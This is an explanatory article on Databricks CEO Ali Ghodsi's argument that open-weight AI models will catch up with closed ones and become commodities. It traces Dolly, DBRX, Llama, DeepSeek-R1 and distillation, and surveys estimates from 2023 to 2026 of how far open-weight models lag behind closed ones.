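# Ali Ghodsi's argument that open-source AI models will beat closed ones

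## What Ghodsi claims, and how the claim began in 2023

Ali Ghodsi, a Swedish-American computer scientist born in Iran in 1978, is the chief executive of Databricks, a San Francisco company that sells software for storing data, analysing it and building AI applications on it. He took his doctorate in Stockholm and moved in 2009 to the University of California, Berkeley, where he helped start Apache Spark, a free program that spreads large data jobs over many computers. He and six colleagues founded Databricks in 2013 to make a business out of Spark, and he has run the company since 2016. Databricks sells Spark as a managed service, running the software and keeping it secure while customers pay for what they use. Ron Gabrisko, the company's revenue chief, said in an interview summarised by 许, in *10年，1百万美元到70亿美元ARR！“当红炸子鸡”Databrick讲述“企业级AI的核心护城河”*, that free users do not become paying ones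 of their own accord, and that customers pay for hosting, security and reliability. By August 2026 investors valued Databricks at $190 billion, and its sales were running at more than $7 billion a year, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Databricks Closes $5 Billion Round at $190 Billion Valuation*.

Since 2023, Ghodsi has applied the lesson of Spark to AI. He argues that language models that anyone can download will catch up with those that OpenAI and a few other labs keep to themselves, and that the models will become cheap commodities.

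### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Makers of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, keep the file private, and customers can use the model only through the maker's products or a paid interface. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the file, so other people can run the model on their own machines and train it further.

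Ghodsi usually says "open source", a term that strictly requires more than releasing the weights. The OSAI Index, a public register that grades models on openness, also checks for documentation of the data and for approved licences on everything, including the data sources and training code. Most of the models he has promoted as open source, including Meta's Llama, are only open-weight.

### Three claims that come apart

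His remarks contain three separate claims. One is that open-weight models catch up in capability. This can be measured by the lag, which is how long an open-weight model takes to match a score that a closed model has reached, and by the score gap between the best model of each sort on the same day. A lag that shrank towards nothing over several years would support him, but a steady lag would not, because it would mean closed models were improving just as fast as open-weight ones. In a conversation published by the venture capital firm a16z, Ghodsi called "all the benchmarks" bullshit, saying that test questions and their answers are on the web, where models pick them up in training. He wanted doctors to write a medical test and keep it secret. By his reasoning, a high score on a public test is weak evidence of any model's capability, open or closed.

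Another claim is that open-weight models take the market, but their share depends heavily on whether it is measured by tokens or by revenue. Tokens, the units in which providers count and bill use, are each about three-quarters of an English word. If open-weight models cost a tenth as much per token as closed ones and handle half of all tokens, they collect about 9% of the money. Ghodsi made his boldest version of the claim in a later Bloomberg interview, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Ali Ghodsi on AI model costs*, where he said that open-source models are "absolutely dominating" when people have the choice to use them. That condition makes the claim hard to refute, since he can always answer a low market share by saying that those customers had no real choice.

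Ghodsi's claim about commodities concerns price. Buyers treat a commodity as interchangeable between sellers, so competition pushes its price towards its cost. Frequent switching, falling prices for the same capability and thin profit margins at the laboratories would support the claim, while a laboratory that kept its customers despite charging far above cost for its best model would be evidence against it. By December 2025 he was making the claim outright. Fortune (2025) reported his view that foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications, were becoming a low-margin commodity because competition was so fierce.

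None of these claims implies another. An open-weight model can be a year behind the frontier (the best capability that any released model has reached) and still win customers because it sorts invoices well enough at a tenth of the price. It can also match the frontier and win few customers if buyers care more about support or the applications built around a model. And models could become commodities even if no open-weight models existed, because four closed laboratories with equally good products could undercut one another until prices fell to cost.

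### Dolly, March and April 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ghodsi told VentureBeat (2023) that it had blown him away, and that he then realised how few companies owned a model large enough to do the same. Databricks responded on 24 March 2023 with Dolly, a small model named after the first cloned mammal. *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), the launch post signed by Ghodsi and eight others, described how the company made the model.

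Databricks began with GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI had trained and given away two years earlier. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion. GPT-J could continue a text but could not follow an instruction: when the team asked it for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, it produced notes on Poe's place in literary history. Databricks then fine-tuned it, which means training an existing model a little further on a small set of examples. The examples, some 50,000 questions and answers, came from Alpaca, a Stanford project that had shown a few weeks before how well this worked on Meta's LLaMA model. After that, GPT-J wrote the letter. "With 30 bucks, one server and three hours", Ghodsi told VentureBeat, the company could teach the model to interact at a human level. (The launch post put the training at 30 minutes.)

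The thirty dollars paid only for the last step. EleutherAI had already paid to train GPT-J, and an OpenAI model had written the Alpaca answers Dolly was trained on, so Dolly's style of answering came partly from the product it was meant to rival. Training one model on another's outputs is now called distillation, and it comes up again in the later history of open-weight models.

Conover and colleagues concluded from this experiment that much of the improvement in models like ChatGPT "may owe to" well-chosen examples of following instructions rather than to bigger or better underlying models. Had that been right, OpenAI's spending on scale would have given it little protection from competitors. The evidence was five pairs of sample answers comparing Dolly with the original GPT-J. Dolly was plainly better in all five, although its list of five science fiction books named *The Hitchhiker's Guide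 to the Galaxy* twice. The comparison did not include ChatGPT, but Databricks still described Dolly as "as magical as ChatGPT", a phrase quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Databricks open-sources an AI it says is as good as ChatGPT* (2023). In Reuters' *Cheaper ChatGPT alternative introduced by Databricks* (2023), Ghodsi acknowledged that the company had released no formal benchmark tests to show that Dolly matched ChatGPT.

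In the launch post, Conover and colleagues hoped that Dolly and similar models would make language models, then limited to a few rich firms, "a commodity every company can own and customize". This differs from the idea Ghodsi put forward in 2025. A model that a company has customised on its own data is not interchangeable with another company's, so "commodity" in 2023 meant something closer to "cheap and widespread". Ghodsi's forecast to Reuters had the same sense. He expected people to make the models smaller and smaller, "and they will be open-sourced", and added, "Everyone will have them."

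At first, Dolly could not be used commercially. Databricks had offered the model for any purpose, but it was trained on the Alpaca answers, which were OpenAI outputs, and OpenAI's terms of service forbade customers to build competing models from those. On the day of the launch, the programmer Willison (2023) called the reuse of that data a shame and guessed that someone would soon make a freely licensed replacement. Databricks did so within three weeks. When customers asked whether they could use Dolly commercially, "the answer was unfortunately 'no'", Ghodsi said in SiliconANGLE's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, an open-source AI like ChatGPT for commercial use* (2023). He told VentureBeat that data licences of this kind had put many supposedly open models under "industrial capture".

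For Dolly 2.0, released on 12 April, Databricks ran a contest among its 5,000 employees, who wrote 15,000 prompts and answers, including brainstorming lists, love poems and summaries of Wikipedia passages. Ghodsi conceded the sample's weakness in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data*: the writers worked for a technology company, most were men, and very few were doctors or musicians. Databricks used the answers to fine-tune Pythia, another EleutherAI model, with 12 billion parameters, and published the weights, training code and data under licences that allow commercial use. Dolly 2.0 was therefore close to open source in the strict sense, as few of the better-known models since have been.

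Dolly 2.0 was not a strong model. Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b Model Card* states that it "is not a state-of-the-art generative language model" and lists programming, mathematics, facts and dates among the things it struggles with. The card also included the benchmark scores that had been missing in March. Dolly 2.0 averaged 0.568 over seven standard tests of knowledge and common sense, below the first Dolly's 0.583, although it had twice the parameters. The untuned Pythia and GPT-J models scored 0.560 and 0.566. Fine-tuning had greatly changed how these models behaved in conversation but had hardly changed what they knew. Dolly is therefore decent evidence that ChatGPT's conversational manner was cheap to copy, but almost no evidence that its underlying ability was. The card's benchmark table also has no closed models to compare against.

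### MosaicML and the case for owning a model

Ghodsi then put a good deal of Databricks' stock behind the argument for open models. Dolly had cost the company very little, but on 26 June 2023 Databricks (2023) announced that it would buy MosaicML, a start-up that helped companies train language models from scratch on their own data, for about $1.3 billion, including payments to keep its staff. Beltran (2023) reported in *Databricks says it’s buying MosaicML in a bid to ‘democratize A.I.’* that MosaicML had 62 employees, so the price came to about $21 million per employee, in stock. The start-up also had little revenue. Ghodsi had met its co-founder Naveen Rao at a conference dinner in March, and the two men described the deal on stage that November, in Newcomer's *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi & MosaicML Founder Naveen Rao Speak at Cerebral Valley*.

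In 2023 Ghodsi gave several reasons why a company would want its own model, most fully in the a16z conversation with the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz, held after the purchase. He repeatedly cited cost, because a very large model is expensive to train and expensive each time someone uses it. He also said chief executives worried about control of their data, which they had decided was a treasure and did not want to hand to OpenAI or Anthropic. Finally, companies asked him for models that did specific tasks, such as spotting one particular manufacturing defect in photographs, rather than models that could answer any question. He said a small model with good data "absolutely can have accuracy that beats the really large model" on such a task, though it could not also do unrelated things like help children with their homework.

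That is the only place in the conversation where Ghodsi describes an open or home-made model beating a large one, and it concerns a single narrow task. He was much more cautious about how open and proprietary models compare overall. "The usual thing we see is that open source lags the proprietary ones", he said, and he called the proprietary product "way ahead". He gave Linux, the free operating system, as a rare case of open source overtaking. When Horowitz asked whether that would happen with AI, he said it was hard to predict. A remark he made a little later best sums up his position in 2023: "Eventually, open source catches up so there's going to be diminishing returns."

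The second half of that sentence matters because he expected the scaling laws, the regular improvement that comes from adding parameters and data together, to "hit walls", which would let the followers catch up with the leaders. He also expected researchers short of computing power to find more efficient methods, weights to leak, and people to train small models on the outputs of large ones. But he acknowledged that anyone who trains a gigantic and really good model typically has no incentive to release it. His 2023 forecast therefore depends heavily on the closed laboratories slowing down. If they kept improving at the same pace, most of his other reasons would explain why open-weight models follow closely, but not why they catch up.

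He also compared large models to the internet routers that made Cisco one of the most valuable companies in the world in 2000. People assumed at the time that whoever built the best routers would own the internet, but much of the value went to later applications such as Uber. The comparison supports the claim about commodities but is not evidence about whether the models are open.

According to Newcomer's summary of the Cerebral Valley talk on 15 November 2023, both men defended open-source models built for specific tasks and rejected the idea that general-purpose models would take over everything. Ghodsi alone called proposals to restrict open models "horrible, horrendous" and said that an open-source ecosystem was essential. Rao dismissed many of those making predictions about AI as "full of shit" and thought cost would hold off any existential danger for a long time. The talk adds less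 than one might expect to Ghodsi's claim that open models will win, because he was arguing that they should be allowed.

### What Databricks stands to gain

Customers who run models on Databricks' platform pay it by the token or rent dedicated capacity. Microsoft, which offers the service on its own cloud, lists the charge for Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick as about 7 billing units per million tokens read and 21 per million written. Databricks also sells closed models by the token, but the laboratory behind a closed model expects a share of the payment. With an open-weight model there is usually no laboratory to pay, so Databricks keeps what is left after computing costs.

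Databricks' larger interest in open models is indirect. Customers use models and data services together, so when models get cheaper, they tend to run more work on the data they keep with Databricks. If customers can also switch models easily, no AI lab can use its hold on them to take over the rest of the business. Databricks' documentation suggests replacing proprietary models with open ones to save money, and switching models when a better one appears. The pressure to cut costs has grown since 2023. Ghodsi told CNBC in June 2026 that profit margins were shrinking as clients deployed huge numbers of AI agents, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. A month later, according to 钛媒体's *Databricks估值飙升1880亿美元，CEO：采用中国开源模型是AI成本控制关键一环* (2026), demand for open models had left the company badly short of processors to run them on.

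So his testimony deserves less weight, as does some testimony that looks independent. The Open Source Initiative's *Three takeaways from Data + AI Summit*, for instance, reported in 2023 that Databricks' clients wanted open models even more than proprietary ones. But the Initiative exists to promote open source, and its writer learned this at Databricks' own conference.

Ghodsi may still be right, even though his commercial interest is a reason to discount his word. He never hid that interest, saying of Dolly 2.0 that "we hope people will train their models on Databricks", and he went against it when he admitted that open source usually lags. He also sees what thousands of companies buy, which most commentators do not. The heads of the closed laboratories have the opposite interest, so their word should be discounted too. Scores, prices and market shares that neither side compiled are better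 evidence than what either side says.

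## From DBRX to Llama and DeepSeek, 2024 to mid-2025

Databricks released DBRX, a large model of its own, on 27 March 2024, nine months after announcing the MosaicML purchase, and let anyone download the weights. *Introducing DBRX* explains that the company built such models to work out a process its customers could follow to train their own. Databricks (2024) wrote in its press release that companies would then "no longer need to rely on a small handful of closed models".

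### DBRX and what it cost

DBRX is a mixture-of-experts model. Part of its network is divided into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DBRX has 132 billion parameters but uses only 36 billion for each token, which reduces the computation needed. Its router picks 4 of 16 experts, while Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and Grok-1, from Elon Musk's xAI, pick 2 of 8. This gives DBRX 1,820 possible combinations of experts, compared with 28 for the other two, and the team found that the extra combinations improved the model. Training used 12 trillion tokens of text and code and 3,072 Nvidia H100 processors, and the main work took three months.

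Databricks published a comparison with closed models, which Dolly had lacked. The scores below are from its launch post, which took the closed models' figures from their makers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks.

| Model | Weights | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | open | 73.7% | 70.1% |
| Grok-1 | open | 73.0% | 63.2% |
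| Mixtral (better of two versions) | open | 71.9% | 54.8% |
| Llama 2 70B (better of two versions) | open | 69.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | closed | 70.0% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 | closed | 86.4% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | closed | 86.8% | 84.9% |

When the scores came in, Ghodsi shouted "Yes!" and asked, "Wait, did we beat Elon's thing?", according to an account quoted in MacDailyNews' *DBRX* (2024). DBRX had beaten Musk's model. The same account called DBRX "shockingly close to GPT-4" on several scores, which is true of programming but not of general knowledge. The GPT-4 figures were already a year old, and Claude 3 Opus, the newest closed model in the table, was well ahead on both tests. The gap was smaller on tasks closer to Databricks customers' work. When the team gave each model ten relevant Wikipedia passages along with a question, DBRX answered 60.0% of the questions correctly on one set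 and 55.0% on another, against 63.9% and 62.9% for GPT-4 Turbo.

SiliconANGLE's *Databricks open-sources its own large language model, DBRX* (2024) reported that Databricks wanted DBRX to draw customers away from closed models. The company cited a survey by a16z, one of its investors, in which nearly 60% of AI leaders were interested in using more open-source models, or in switching to them, once fine-tuned ones roughly matched closed models. In March 2024, open models roughly matched GPT-3.5 but not the best closed models.

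DBRX's lead over other open-weight models lasted about three weeks. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April, which Fortune (2024) described as an attempt to match some of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were offering. Meta reported that the 70-billion-parameter version scored 82.0% on MMLU and 81.7% on HumanEval.

Databricks originally put the cost of DBRX at about $10 million. In June 2026, in Newcomer's *DATABRICKS CEO ALI GHODSI*, Ghodsi said the company had spent about $20 million on the computing cluster, with only $4 million of that going to the run that produced the model. The rest went to idle machines, mistakes and smaller trial runs, because, he said, "you don't just yolo" a month of training. Announced training costs often cover only the final run, which in this case was about a fifth of the total.

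### Relying on Meta

Databricks could afford $20 million, but it could not easily justify spending that much, and then much more, every few months to keep up with companies many times its size. Ghodsi drew this conclusion himself in early 2025, when Meta invested in Databricks. He said in a CNBC interview carried by NBC Philadelphia that Meta had plenty of money to spend on training models, and that Databricks could use its own money in other ways. The article cited how quickly other models had passed DBRX as one reason the alliance made sense.

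Meta also seemed to solve a problem that Ghodsi had raised in 2023, the lack of any incentive to release a really good model. Meta makes its money from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a July 2024 letter that "selling access to AI models isn't [Meta's] business model", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *Meta's LlamaCon was all about undercutting OpenAI*. Meta lost no sales by giving models away, and doing so hurt rivals that did sell access.

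The letter accompanied Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta’s AI strategy*, published in researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, judged it the first open-weight launch that seemed fair to compare with closed frontier models. Llama 3.1's licence let developers use the model's outputs as training data, which OpenAI's terms had forbidden in the case of Dolly. Databricks backed the release from the first day, and Zuckerberg's letter named it among the companies launching services to help customers fine-tune and distil the models.

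Meta's investment was part of a $10 billion round. Ghodsi would not tell CNBC how much of it came from Meta or whether Meta was a customer. He said he and Zuckerberg had discussed open-source software, and that Zuckerberg "cares a lot about open-source models and Llama".

In 2023 Ghodsi had expected open models to improve through many separate channels. By early 2025 he was also counting on a single rich sponsor, Meta, which could withdraw its support. Meta's investment in Databricks is another reason to discount his praise of Llama, since it made Meta a shareholder as well as a supplier.

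### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of "reasoning" model with o1 a few months earlier. Nvidia's shares plummeted a week after R1's release, Goldman (2025) reported in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*, and investors asked what would happen to companies that sold what DeepSeek gave away. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told her that OpenAI and Anthropic had "momentary advantages" but no durable protection.

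*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, mostly describes reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, although much of the discussion credited DeepSeek's success to distillation. DeepSeek started from V3, a general model it had trained earlier, and gave it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model made a group of attempts at each problem, a simple program checked the final answers, and training made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The size of each adjustment depended on the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. If 4 attempts out of 16 were right, each right one scored about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A success therefore counted for more on a hard problem, where successes were rare, than on an easy one.

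In the purest version of the experiment, R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions at this stage, from people or other models. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples and then added further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for o1.

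Distillation came afterwards. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* describes the general idea as using a big, expensive "teacher" model to train a "student" for less. In the form that matters here, it works like this:

1. Developers collect a large number of questions.
2. The teacher answers them, ideally with its working.
3. The developers throw out answers that are wrong or badly written.
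4. They train the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, just as it once learned to predict ordinary text.

Training the student doesn't require the teacher's parameters, so access to a paid interface is enough. DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher and fine-tuned six smaller models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with R1's answers. One of these, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on AIME. When DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning directly on a Qwen model of the same size, that model scored only 47.0%.

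OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's own models. It told the Financial Times on 28 January that it had seen evidence of this, according to KrASIA's *What is AI distillation and what does it mean for OpenAI?*, but it did not publish the evidence. *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, repeated the charge. The allegation is plausible, because developers had been training on ChatGPT's answers since before Dolly. But it would not account for all of R1, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so nobody could simply collect it and train on it. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied having deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that web pages in V3's training data contained some.

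### Interviewing Einstein

Ghodsi's best-known remark on distillation appeared in late January 2025, in The Wall Street Journal's *Why ‘Distillation’ Has Become the Scariest Word for AI Companies*, by Miles Kruppa and Deepa Seetharaman. He compared distillation to interviewing Einstein for a couple of hours and walking out "almost as knowledgeable as him in physics". In February he told CNBC, in remarks that Newsio (2025) reprinted, that the technique was "so extremely powerful and so extremely cheap", and available to anyone.

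There was good evidence that distillation was cheap. The Wall Street Journal reported that NovaSky, a laboratory at Berkeley, had spent $450 distilling an open-weight Alibaba model into one that NovaSky said was on par with a recent OpenAI release. Dolly had similarly shown in 2023 that a model could cheaply learn a conversational manner. NovaSky's model also learned to solve problems, which was a larger part of what OpenAI was selling.

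But the comparison explains why a lead is short, not why the leader would lose it. The interviewer learns almost as much as Einstein knows about the physics Einstein has already done. To get the next theory, he must wait for Einstein to finish it and interview him again, or work it out himself. Similarly, a laboratory that relies on distillation can follow very closely and at low cost, but it still needs another laboratory ahead of it.

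Student models do sometimes surpass their teachers. Developers can combine the outputs of several teachers, discard the mistakes, and then let the student improve by trial and error, but that last step, which could take a student well beyond its teachers, is expensive again. DeepSeek reached much the same conclusion about its own experiments: distilling a strong model into a small one works very well, but going beyond the current limits may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. R1-Zero is therefore better evidence that an open-weight laboratory might one day overtake the closed ones, because it learned to reason without copying a teacher's solutions. Even there DeepSeek was following OpenAI, which had already shown that such a model could be built. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about four months for September 2026,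 which is what one would expect from fast followers.

Distillation could also weaken the leaders it depends on. The investor Mike Volpi asked in The Wall Street Journal whether leading still pays if it costs "eight times as much as the fast follower". If not, the leaders will spend less and the followers will have less to copy. The leaders could also make copying harder, as Sacks expected American companies to do. By September 2026 large technology companies and national security experts were calling for action against Chinese distillation, according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said he would do nothing and suggested that American laboratories might distil as well. Databricks's own licence for DBRX forbade people to use the model's outputs to improve other language models.

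Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded to the excitement in a blog post quoted by The Wall Street Journal. He wrote that DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve" and did not fundamentally change the economics of advanced AI. He thought V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older and cost less, but not by nearly as much as people claimed. The widely repeated figure of $5.6 million for V3 covered only the final training run, so the DBRX accounts give his caution some support. However, Amodei runs a closed laboratory and had a strong incentive to play DeepSeek down.

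His reply is an objection to the idea that R1 had ended the closed laboratories' lead. If training gets cheaper for everyone, the leaders can spend the savings on a better model. It is a much weaker objection to the rest of Ghodsi's argument. With costs falling steadily, this year's frontier capabilities will soon be cheap, and a customer who needs nothing better has little reason to keep paying a premium. Kruppa and Seetharaman noted that OpenAI and Google were still ahead of DeepSeek in the most widely used rankings, but that many customers were happy with slightly worse models that cost much less.

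### LlamaCon and Meta's later course

R1 embarrassed Meta, which had spent two years promoting Llama as the open alternative, because a much smaller company now had the open model that everyone was talking about. "This was theirs to lose", the AI consultant Reuven Cohen told Goldman. In January 2025, Zuckerberg said that Llama 3 was meant to make open source competitive with closed models and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (Willison, 2025). When Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April, he said that open-source AI was starting to take the lead (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Databricks offered the mid-sized model, Maverick, to its customers and praised its quality and speed.

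Ghodsi and Zuckerberg talked on stage on 29 April at LlamaCon, Meta's first conference for Llama developers. Meta's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg and Ali Ghodsi* (2025) billed the talk as being about the importance of open-source AI. Winkler's *Meta's LLM conference LlamaCon* gives the fullest report of what Ghodsi said. Ghodsi said that customers were already using language models in many projects. He also argued that if a model could read millions of tokens at once, there would be no need to search a company's documents first and give the model only the relevant passages. Winkler doubted this because searching is many orders of magnitude cheaper.

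At Meta's conference, Ghodsi asked for smaller models, models that reason, and closer integration of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Zuckerberg mentioned an internal project called "Little Llama", but Meta had no reasoning model to offer. The evening before, the Chinese company Alibaba had presented its open-weight Qwen3 models, which Winkler thought met all of these requests much better.

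Zuckerberg's answer to that may be the best argument from the conversation. He told Ghodsi that he regarded any laboratory that releases its models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, as an ally against the closed ones, according to a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana. He said part of the value of open source is that "you can mix and match", taking whichever model is better at a given thing. This suits a company like Databricks very well, because it can host whichever open-weight model is ahead, but it is less good for Meta, whose own model becomes as easy to replace as any other.

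By Winkler's count, Llama 4 Maverick ranked 38th and DeepSeek seventh at the time of the conference on LM Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The ranking was disputed, partly because Meta had first entered a specially tuned version of Maverick, which placed second. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture from October 2026, includes Llama 3.1 in a timeline of key open-weight models but leaves out Llama 4. From that point until August 2026, every entry except OpenAI's gpt-oss is Chinese. Ghodsi's bet on Meta as the supplier had failed within months, but his broader bet that somebody with money would keep releasing good weights had not.

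Meta then closed its models, as a sponsor always can. It initially withheld the weights of its next family, Muse, then returned to open weights in stages during 2026. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a slimmed-down model. Dent (2026) put "open source" in quotation marks when describing it in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*. On 15 October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, which Chen (2026) reported as a reversal in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

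Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 of Meta's Muse Spark, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that two linked Apple desktop computers could run it. That title ranks the model only among US ones, which leaves room for stronger Chinese models. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but not all, use the model for free. Meta named seven companies that would run the model for customers and four places to download it, and Databricks was on neither list.

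## How far open models have trailed closed ones, 2023 to 2026

Ghodsi predicted in 2023 that open source would eventually catch up, but he did not say how to tell when it had. Several groups have since measured how far open models trail closed ones, and their figures for 2026 range from about two months to about ten. The figures differ mostly because the groups use different tests and rules for what counts as catching up.

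### Lag and score gap

On a chart of the best scores over time, closed and open-weight models form two lines that rise in steps, with the closed line on top. The horizontal distance between them is the lag in months, and the vertical distance is the score gap in points.

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which became the best open-weight model. It scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis calculates by combining a model's results on a set of difficult tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag from the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months before GLM-5.2. By June the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, 9 points more than GLM-5.2.

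A lag of 3.4 months sounds short and a gap of 9 points sounds wide, but both figures are right. The closed frontier had risen by about 9 points in those 3.4 months, or 2.6 points a month. As a rule of thumb:

score gap ≈ lag × monthly rise of the closed frontier

If the frontier had risen by only one point a month, the same lag would have left a gap of 3.4 points. Open-weight developers can therefore shorten their lag and still fall further behind in points if closed laboratories speed up enough.

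When the best closed models improve slowly, an open model can trail by many months and still be nearly as capable. According to Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the field for roughly a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The open-weight DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release on Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-4o within a week of DeepSeek-V2, but it scored only about three points higher, so someone who chose the open model in May 2024 gave up fairly little.

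The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own evaluations of GLM-5.2 and found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. By that measure GLM-5.2 was six months behind, compared with 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch has published estimates of this lag since 2024. That year, its researcher Ben Cottier told TIME that the best open model matched closed ones "with a lag of about one year". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

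In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at only 3.5 months and the average score gap at 7 ECI points. Both estimates were uncertain, with 90% intervals of 1.1 to 5.3 months and 0 to 14 points. Most of the drop from the earlier lag estimate must come from a change in method rather than a rapid catch-up, because the new average covered the whole period from January 2023, including the months behind the earlier estimate. Both methods give a similar lag for GPT-4, which open-weight models took 16 months to match by the old method and 14 by the new one. But the new figure averaged the lag over every score level, including levels that open-weight models reached soon after closed ones. Epoch now rated Llama 3.1 405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time. It also counted an open-weight model as having caught up when the difference in scores was not statistically significant.

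Open models caught up completely with closed ones in the summer of 2024, then fell behind again in September when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models.

The next estimate, from May 2026, was four months and 8 points (7 to 11). This time, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and measured the time back to the most recent closed leader that was not significantly better. To decide what was significant, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch simply required them to have the higher score.

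Epoch called the gap slightly larger than in October, but the evidence for that is thin. The new estimate of four months is well within the earlier interval, and the two estimates average different things, one over days in a five-month period and the other over score levels spanning nearly three years. The new estimate is much better evidence that the gap had not closed.

Epoch AI found that the closed frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points corresponds to nearly seven months, which fits the strict figure of six months better than the headline figure of four.

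The latest estimates of the lag are longer still, but they cover particular skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities in October 2026, matching the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In September, open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Neither result shows that the overall lag has grown since May, because Epoch had not measured these skills separately then.

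### Timing the catch-up with a single model

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that no fixed set of tests can cover several years, because developers train for a popular test until every good model does well on it. They instead divided the history into three periods, picked tests suited to each, and measured how long open-weight models took to match a leading closed model from the start of the period.

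In the reasoning period, open models took 8.5 months to catch up with closed ones, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, in May 2025. In the current period of agents, they took 4.8 months, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, in April 2026. Cloutier and colleagues concluded that the catch-up time halves with each period.

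Three periods are not many to base a trend on, and the result depends heavily on which closed model is used. They started the agent period with Opus 4.5 because experts found it the most reliable, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests. Measured against GPT-5.2, the time open-weight models took to catch up fell from 8.5 months to 6, an improvement but much less than a halving. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released two newer versions of Opus.

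Cloutier and colleagues were scathing about the original R1, which had caused alarm in January 2025, writing that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". This is surely an exaggeration, but a model can score near the frontier on mathematics tests and still be of little use for the work customers pay for. They thought the models of summer 2026 were different, since GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Kimi K3 even beat Claude Fable 5 on their composite score. They still preferred Fable for their own daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic had built around it and partly because they did not trust benchmarks to reflect real tasks.

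### Public tests, private tests and unreleased models

Some tests now keep their questions private, as Ghodsi wanted in 2023, and open-weight models do worse on them.

*How far behind are open models* (2026), by Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs one of these private tests, and others, measured the lag on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model reached each one. In May 2026 the lag was roughly four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. A likely reason for the difference is that open-weight developers tune their models harder to the public tests, or fail to keep the questions out of their training data. Epoch says its own estimates may be too low for the same reason.

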